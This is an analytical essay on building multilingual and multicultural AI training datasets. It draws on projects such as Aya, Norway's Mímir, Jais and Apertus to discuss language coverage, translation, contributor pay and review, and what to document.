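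Adequate service is the best main standard for an assistant offered to the public, because people use its answers and never see the percentages in its dataset. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, defining bias as uneven performance across languages under similar test conditions. By that definition, however, a developer could reduce bias by making the assistant worse in English. Setting a minimum level of performance avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the level, and 0.7 may be good enough for recipes but dangerous for doses of medicine.

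The minimum should also reflect what people give up by switching languages. Counting the 6.8 million bilingual people as served is reasonable when they are filling out a tax form, but much less so when they are writing a condolence message to a grandmother who speaks only the local language.

Community control works better as a limit on how a developer may reach the minimum than as a replacement for the minimum. It is clearest where a community has an organisation that can give or refuse permission, and it means little for a language with 90 million speakers and no such organisation. Before recommending more data in the local language, the auditor should find out what its speakers want, because they may prefer a better assistant in the national language and no data collection in their own.

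## How to build a dataset that covers more languages and cultures

If speakers want an assistant in their language, the people planning it should first settle who can approve or stop a release. In Norway, for example, the culture ministry asked the National Library to measure how much publishers' texts improve Norwegian models, after publishers demanded compensation for the use of those texts in AI. The library and two universities trained several models for this project, called Mímir. As de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, some rights-holders demanded a reinterpretation of their agreements after seeing the results, and the team had to withhold models it had planned to release. It trained replacements that left out about a billion words of newspaper text, and they performed about as well.

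Contributors to Aya, a multilingual dataset from 2024, had a say during the project but very little afterwards. Cohere's research arm ran the project with volunteer "Language Ambassadors", held monthly meetings that anyone could attend, and let people take on roles as their interests changed. Singh and colleagues report that contributors argued with the coordinators about what counts as a language rather than a dialect. But the project released everything under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets any company use the data for any purpose and can't be revoked. That suits a volunteer who wants her language in as many products as possible, but it wouldn't suit a community that wants the kind of control Te Hiku Media's licence gives to Māori.

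### Choosing languages and varieties

Aya's organisers started from the 101 languages covered by mT5, a base model from Google, because fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model a language it has never seen. Google's earlier selection of web text therefore determined the list, which didn't include Wolof. Enough volunteers wrote in Wolof for it to enter the dataset anyway, but Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Model*, had to leave those examples out when they fine-tuned mT5. A team that wants to serve Wolof speakers needs to check that the base model covers Wolof before recruiting volunteers.

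The organisers included the 65 languages that had at least 50 contributions. Coverage varied widely among them. Kurdish had 79 examples, while Malagasy had 14,597.

Varieties within a language are harder to plan for. Only 6.6 per cent of Aya's registered users named a dialect they spoke, and the Malay data has no contributions in the regional dialects of several Malaysian states. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples may contain a lot about France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal, although one French example they print concerns a novelist from Acadia, on Canada's east coast. They also kept languages separate to make the data easier to sort, so the data leaves out the mixing of languages that is normal in many multilingual places.

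An optional dialect label records this problem but doesn't fix it. A project can set a target for each variety before it starts, and tell reviewers not to "correct" a dialect into the standard form. Norway has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and de la Rosa and colleagues tested their models in both. Testing both is a sensible minimum, because otherwise a model could do well on Norwegian while writing only Bokmål, the majority's form.

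Adding languages may also make a model worse. Cohere's next model, Aya-23, covered 23 languages instead of 101, and *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) attributes the cut to a belief that the extra languages were hurting performance. According to *ChiKhaPo* (2025), Aya-23 outperforms the older model in all 23. But the two models also differ in design, so the comparison can't show how much covering fewer languages helped.

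Üstün and colleagues have better evidence on whether adding languages lowers accuracy. When they extended an existing instruction dataset from 46 languages to 101 and used it to tune the same base model, average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from about 73 to 66 per cent. More than half of the extended dataset came from a handful of sources, repeated across languages. With a more varied dataset in the same 101 languages, accuracy rose to 75 per cent. This suggests that at least part of the drop in accuracy came from poor data in the added languages, rather than from the number of languages.

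### Writing, translating or generating the examples

Translation is good enough for arithmetic and much of science, but not for tenancy law. Aya's organisers combined translation with human writing and templates. Fluent speakers wrote or edited the 204,114 examples in the Aya dataset. The much larger Aya Collection, with 513 million examples in 114 languages, also includes existing datasets converted in two ways. For 44 datasets, speakers wrote templates that turn each entry into an instruction and a response. The organisers also translated 19 English datasets with NLLB, a model from Meta. People individually wrote or edited only about one in 2,500 examples in the collection, so an auditor would be wrong to describe the whole collection as human-written.

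Üstün and colleagues tested three mixes of these sources, each with a training budget of 25 million examples. The rest of each mix came from templates and older public datasets.

| Mix | Aya dataset (%) | Translated (%) | Unfamiliar tasks (% correct) | Translation into English (BLEU) | Summaries (ROUGE) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human-written | 25 | 45 | 73.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 77.9 |
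| More translated | 10 | 70 | 73.9 | 29.1 | 22.0 | 77.8 |
| More templates | 20 | 30 | 75.1 | 25.0 | 23.2 | 78.8 |

The developers chose the mix with the most translated data for the final model. They write that the mix with the most human-written data commonly did worst, and they suspect overfitting, because each of those examples appeared more than 30 times in training. The scores in the table don't support this. The human-written mix is level with the translated one on every measure except translation, and the template mix, which repeated the same examples about 25 times, did best on three of the four measures.

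The final choice also rested on open-ended writing, where GPT-4 preferred the translated mix in 47 per cent of comparisons and the template mix in 31 per cent. The paper reports no such comparison for the human-written mix, though writing is where examples by fluent speakers should help most. The experiment therefore gives a developer little reason to avoid human-written data. But 200,000 examples are a small part of a training run of this size, so a developer has to decide how often to repeat them.

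Nearly a quarter of the chosen mix was synthetic. ChatGPT users had written the prompts in English, Cohere's Command model wrote new answers, and NLLB translated both into 93 languages. When the researchers added an instruction to reject harmful requests, the model's refusals often included a statement, in the user's language, that Cohere had trained it. Üstün and colleagues assume that the model had learned to refuse from Command's answers. Command's way of refusing politely can spread to dozens of languages through the same process.

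Localising translated examples is a possible compromise. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) compares localised instruction data with plain machine translation in 36 European languages. The clearest result is for Scottish Gaelic, where a small Microsoft model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 0.066 to 0.155 after training on plain translations, and to 0.203 after training on the localised data. In many other languages, scores for the different versions of the data differed by around 0.01. These scores also don't measure whether an answer suits the local culture.

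Original examples can also cover a narrow range of subjects. If organisers ask for "culture", contributors will tend to supply what they would show a visitor. The examples that Singh and colleagues print include the Igbo new yam festival, the Malay dish nasi lemak and a Brazilian dance called the xaxado. These are worth having, but a model trained on a dataset full of them would mainly learn to describe a culture to tourists. A better example is a Malay riddle that asks which brand of window most people use. The answer is Microsoft, and the joke works only for Malay speakers who know some English. The Telugu volunteers added as many *sathakams* as they could find. Schools teach this form of verse, but chatbots could provide little information about it.

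Organisers can collect a wider range of examples by asking contributors what they last needed help with. The answers are more likely to include everyday problems, such as writing a letter to a landlord or disputing a bus fare. Organisers can then check what share of the examples about a place concern festivals, food and famous people.

### Recruiting, crediting and paying contributors

The devices and sign-in methods a project supports affect who takes part. Aya's website worked on phones as well as computers, and 46 per cent of users reached it by phone. At first people could sign in only through Discord, a chat service that is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organisers added Google sign-in. Of the 2,997 people who registered, more than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35, and 68 per cent were men. India had the most, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan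 had one each.

Many more people registered than stayed active. The average contributor was active on five days. The median language had 15 contributors, and in 12 languages five or fewer people wrote all the examples. One person wrote all the Zulu examples, and one wrote all the Sindhi examples. Participation was sometimes low for reasons unrelated to the project's design. For example, the Burmese group began with 35 keen volunteers but stopped when fighting in Myanmar made it impossible to continue.

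A count of contributors can hide this kind of concentration, but the entropy measure for languages works for people as well. Suppose a language has 15 contributors, one of whom wrote 80 per cent of the examples while the other 14 shared the rest equally. Then

$$e^H = e^{-0.8\ln 0.8 \,-\, 0.2\ln(0.2/14)} \approx 2.8$$

so the data is about as varied in authorship as if three people had written equal amounts. Organisers who calculate this every month can look for more contributors while there is still time, or cap how much one person may add.

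Aya's contributors were unpaid. They earned points on a public leaderboard, and the organisers sent gifts to committed volunteers where delivery was possible. Shipping a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost 294 US dollars, and no carrier they tried would deliver to Somalia or Yemen. Singh and colleagues describe motives such as community, identity and social justice. Some people contributed alongside their grandparents, and the Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data for voice tools for people who can't read. These motives deserve to be taken seriously, but a commercial company led the project, the data has commercial value, and unpaid work favours people with free time and a reliable internet connection.

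A company could have afforded to pay the volunteers. If each example took ten minutes, the dataset took about 34,000 hours, which would cost roughly £300,000 at the £9 an hour that PRISM paid its participants. But pay can attract people who paste in a chatbot's answers. A project could pay for a fixed amount of work in languages with few volunteers and still accept unpaid contributions in other languages.

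Projects should credit contributors in more than a leaderboard. The Aya paper has 33 named authors, several of them from outside companies and universities. That is generous by the standards of the field, but it is still only about one in 90 contributors. A project can let each person choose between being named in the dataset's documentation and staying anonymous, which may be safer in a country at war.

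### Reviewing the examples

In the Aya project, one person wrote an example, a second could edit it, and a third rated the edit. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score for each contributor, which averaged the ratings their examples had received from others working in the same language. Sindhi had only one contributor, so nobody could have caught that person's mistakes. A project in this position needs a paid outside reviewer, perhaps from a university or the diaspora.

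Rewards can change what people submit. A new example earned two points. A thorough edit earned three, one each for rating the example, changing the instruction and changing the response. The guidelines also urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. After the quality score appeared, contributions became longer and more numerous. Longer examples tended to get higher approval, but the correlation was only 0.27, and some requests need a short answer. In Yoruba, the average response was about 26 times as long as the instruction. A reviewer could also earn points under such a system by rewriting a dialect in the standard language.

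The rewards for editing also affect the dataset's reported size. The dataset includes 43,641 edited examples alongside their originals, and an edit had to change only five characters to qualify. Without the edited versions, the dataset has at most 160,473 different examples. Having both versions is useful for studying how people edit, but a developer who trains on both gives extra weight to the examples that reviewers chose to revise.

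Reviewers should start checking contributions early. One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Arabic that each consisted of a piece of text and its continuation, with no instruction. Checking each contributor's first 20 examples would have prevented this.

### What Aya's models gained, and what came after

Üstün and colleagues compared their model, Aya, with two others also built on mT5, so the instruction data explains most of the difference. Professional raters preferred Aya's answers 77 per cent of the time on average. On translated exam questions with four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent, Aya scored 37 per cent and the other two about 31. Translation improved most in languages with little data.

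The raters worked in only seven of the model's 101 languages (English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Russian, Hindi and Serbian), and all seven have plenty of data. The requests came from Dolly, and the Aya team had selected them to avoid references to particular cultures or places. One of the rival models gave very short answers, averaging 49 characters, compared with 310 for Aya. So the result is good evidence that the data made mT5 a more helpful assistant, but it doesn't show that Aya had learned more about life in Madagascar or served Yoruba speakers well. Raters also noticed poor grammar, especially in Russian and Serbian, which the developers partly blame on translated training data.

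Cohere returned to broad coverage in February 2026. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe a model small enough to run on modest hardware, with 3.35 billion parameters and 70 languages. This time Cohere trained its own base model. It also released three versions specialised by region, along with one meant to serve all languages evenly. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives scores on Belebele, a reading test in many languages, for the general version and two rivals of similar size. These are six of the 46 languages tested:

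| Model | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Serbian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global (Canada) | 74.4 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 91.4 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (United States) | 83.6 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 46.4 | 60.1 |

Tiny Aya's scores vary far less between languages than Llama's, which drop by 37 points from English to Serbian. But Qwen is about as consistent as Tiny Aya across these six languages and scores 14 to 22 points higher in each, so a Serbian speaker who needs a model to understand a text would probably be better served by Qwen. Tiny Aya ought to have an advantage in languages with little data, and none of the six is one. But *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) found that Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the best-resourced languages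 and underperformed in the others.

Two later decisions by Cohere Labs affect anyone who hopes to build on this work. Its *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker* describes a version for 44 languages plus English that learned to reason from examples written in English, so it may reason in English before answering a Swahili question in Swahili. Tiny Aya's licence also rules out commercial use, so a start-up in Nairobi could not build a product on it, but could build one on the volunteers' examples, because the 2024 model and data were free for any purpose.

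### Projects run from the places concerned

A local institution can choose the subjects and keep control of the result. But it still needs a base model, enough text and a way to judge answers, and it often gets these from abroad.

Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Jais and Jais-chat*, built an Arabic model in the United Arab Emirates with the American chip company Cerebras. Training their own base model let them use their own tokenizer, which splits the average Arabic word into about one token. GPT-2's produces more than four, so Jais needs less computation to process Arabic. But an auditor who recorded only "Emirati model, Arabic data" would miss how much of the training data was in English, translated from English or collected abroad. English made up 59 per cent of the base model's training text, and they tuned the assistant on 6 million English examples and 3.6 million Arabic ones.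 A quarter of the distinct Arabic text was machine-translated from English books and Wikipedia, and about 40 per cent of the untranslated Arabic came from a collection assembled in Beijing.

The Norwegian project is a better test of a small, locally written dataset. Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 instructions covering reading comprehension, words and expressions, and Norwegian culture. De la Rosa and colleagues used them to tune four models, two trained from scratch and two built on a model from the French company Mistral. All four improved across 28 Norwegian tasks. Tuning took about 14 hours of processor time per model, while training a base model from scratch took 50,000, so a small institution can do the tuning.

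However, the experiment did not compare against 5,000 translated examples, so the gain may have come from instruction tuning in general rather than from local authorship. The models built on Mistral's also generally beat those trained from scratch. For a language with about five million speakers, starting from a foreign model may give better results, even if the new model keeps the foreign model's defaults.

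Switzerland's Apertus goes furthest in avoiding this. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained base models on text in 1,811 languages, then tuned them on data in 149, including new datasets for Romansh and for African languages. Before tuning, the smaller Apertus scored 66.5 per cent on a multilingual reasoning test, about five points above the Llama and Qwen models of similar size, but it scored two to three points below them on an English reasoning test. Training on text in more languages therefore seems to have improved results outside English and slightly lowered them in English.

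For contested subjects, the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter with 11 principles and surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3 per cent agreed with the principles on average. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the survey doesn't establish this. Hardly anyone anywhere objects to clear answers or preventing harm, and the team surveyed nobody outside Switzerland for comparison. Respondents also ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss principle, among the less important.

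Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, then scored possible answers from 1 to 9 against the charter, and the team used those scores to train Apertus. For uncontroversial subjects, the scores came from a reward model built on Meta's Llama. To check Qwen's scoring, the team had the same model make a good answer worse in steps and tested whether it could detect the decline. This shows that Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not that it interprets "respect" or "neutrality" as a Swiss person would. Having Swiss residents score a few hundred of the same answers would test that directly.

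Local projects can still supply knowledge that foreign data lacks, and the Swiss team published enough detail for outsiders to find the weak points in its work. But training a borrowed base model on local instructions doesn't remove the influence of the web text it was pretrained on, and how a local charter is interpreted depends on the model used as the judge.

Local control can also narrow the range of views in the data. The Tajik assistant Soro relied partly on ministry textbooks, and a charter written at two Swiss universities reflects those universities' view of Switzerland. A project can reduce this risk by labelling official sources and asking people from minorities, different regions and opposing political camps to write about the same subjects. Where their answers conflict, keeping both is more accurate than choosing one as the national view.

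### What to document

| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Governance | Who can approve a release, change the licence or remove examples; what communities agreed to or refused |
| Languages and varieties | Target and actual number of examples for each; varieties left out; whether the base model covers them |
| Origin of each example | Written, edited, templated, translated or generated; every model used, with its developer |
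| Subjects | How contributors were prompted; official sources; share of local examples about festivals, food and famous people |
| Contributors | Number and equally active number, $e^H$, for each language; location, pay and form of credit |
| Review | Share of examples that a second speaker read; rules on dialect; edited versions kept beside their originals |
| Results | Scores by language, with human raters in the smallest ones; a comparison with translated data of the same size |
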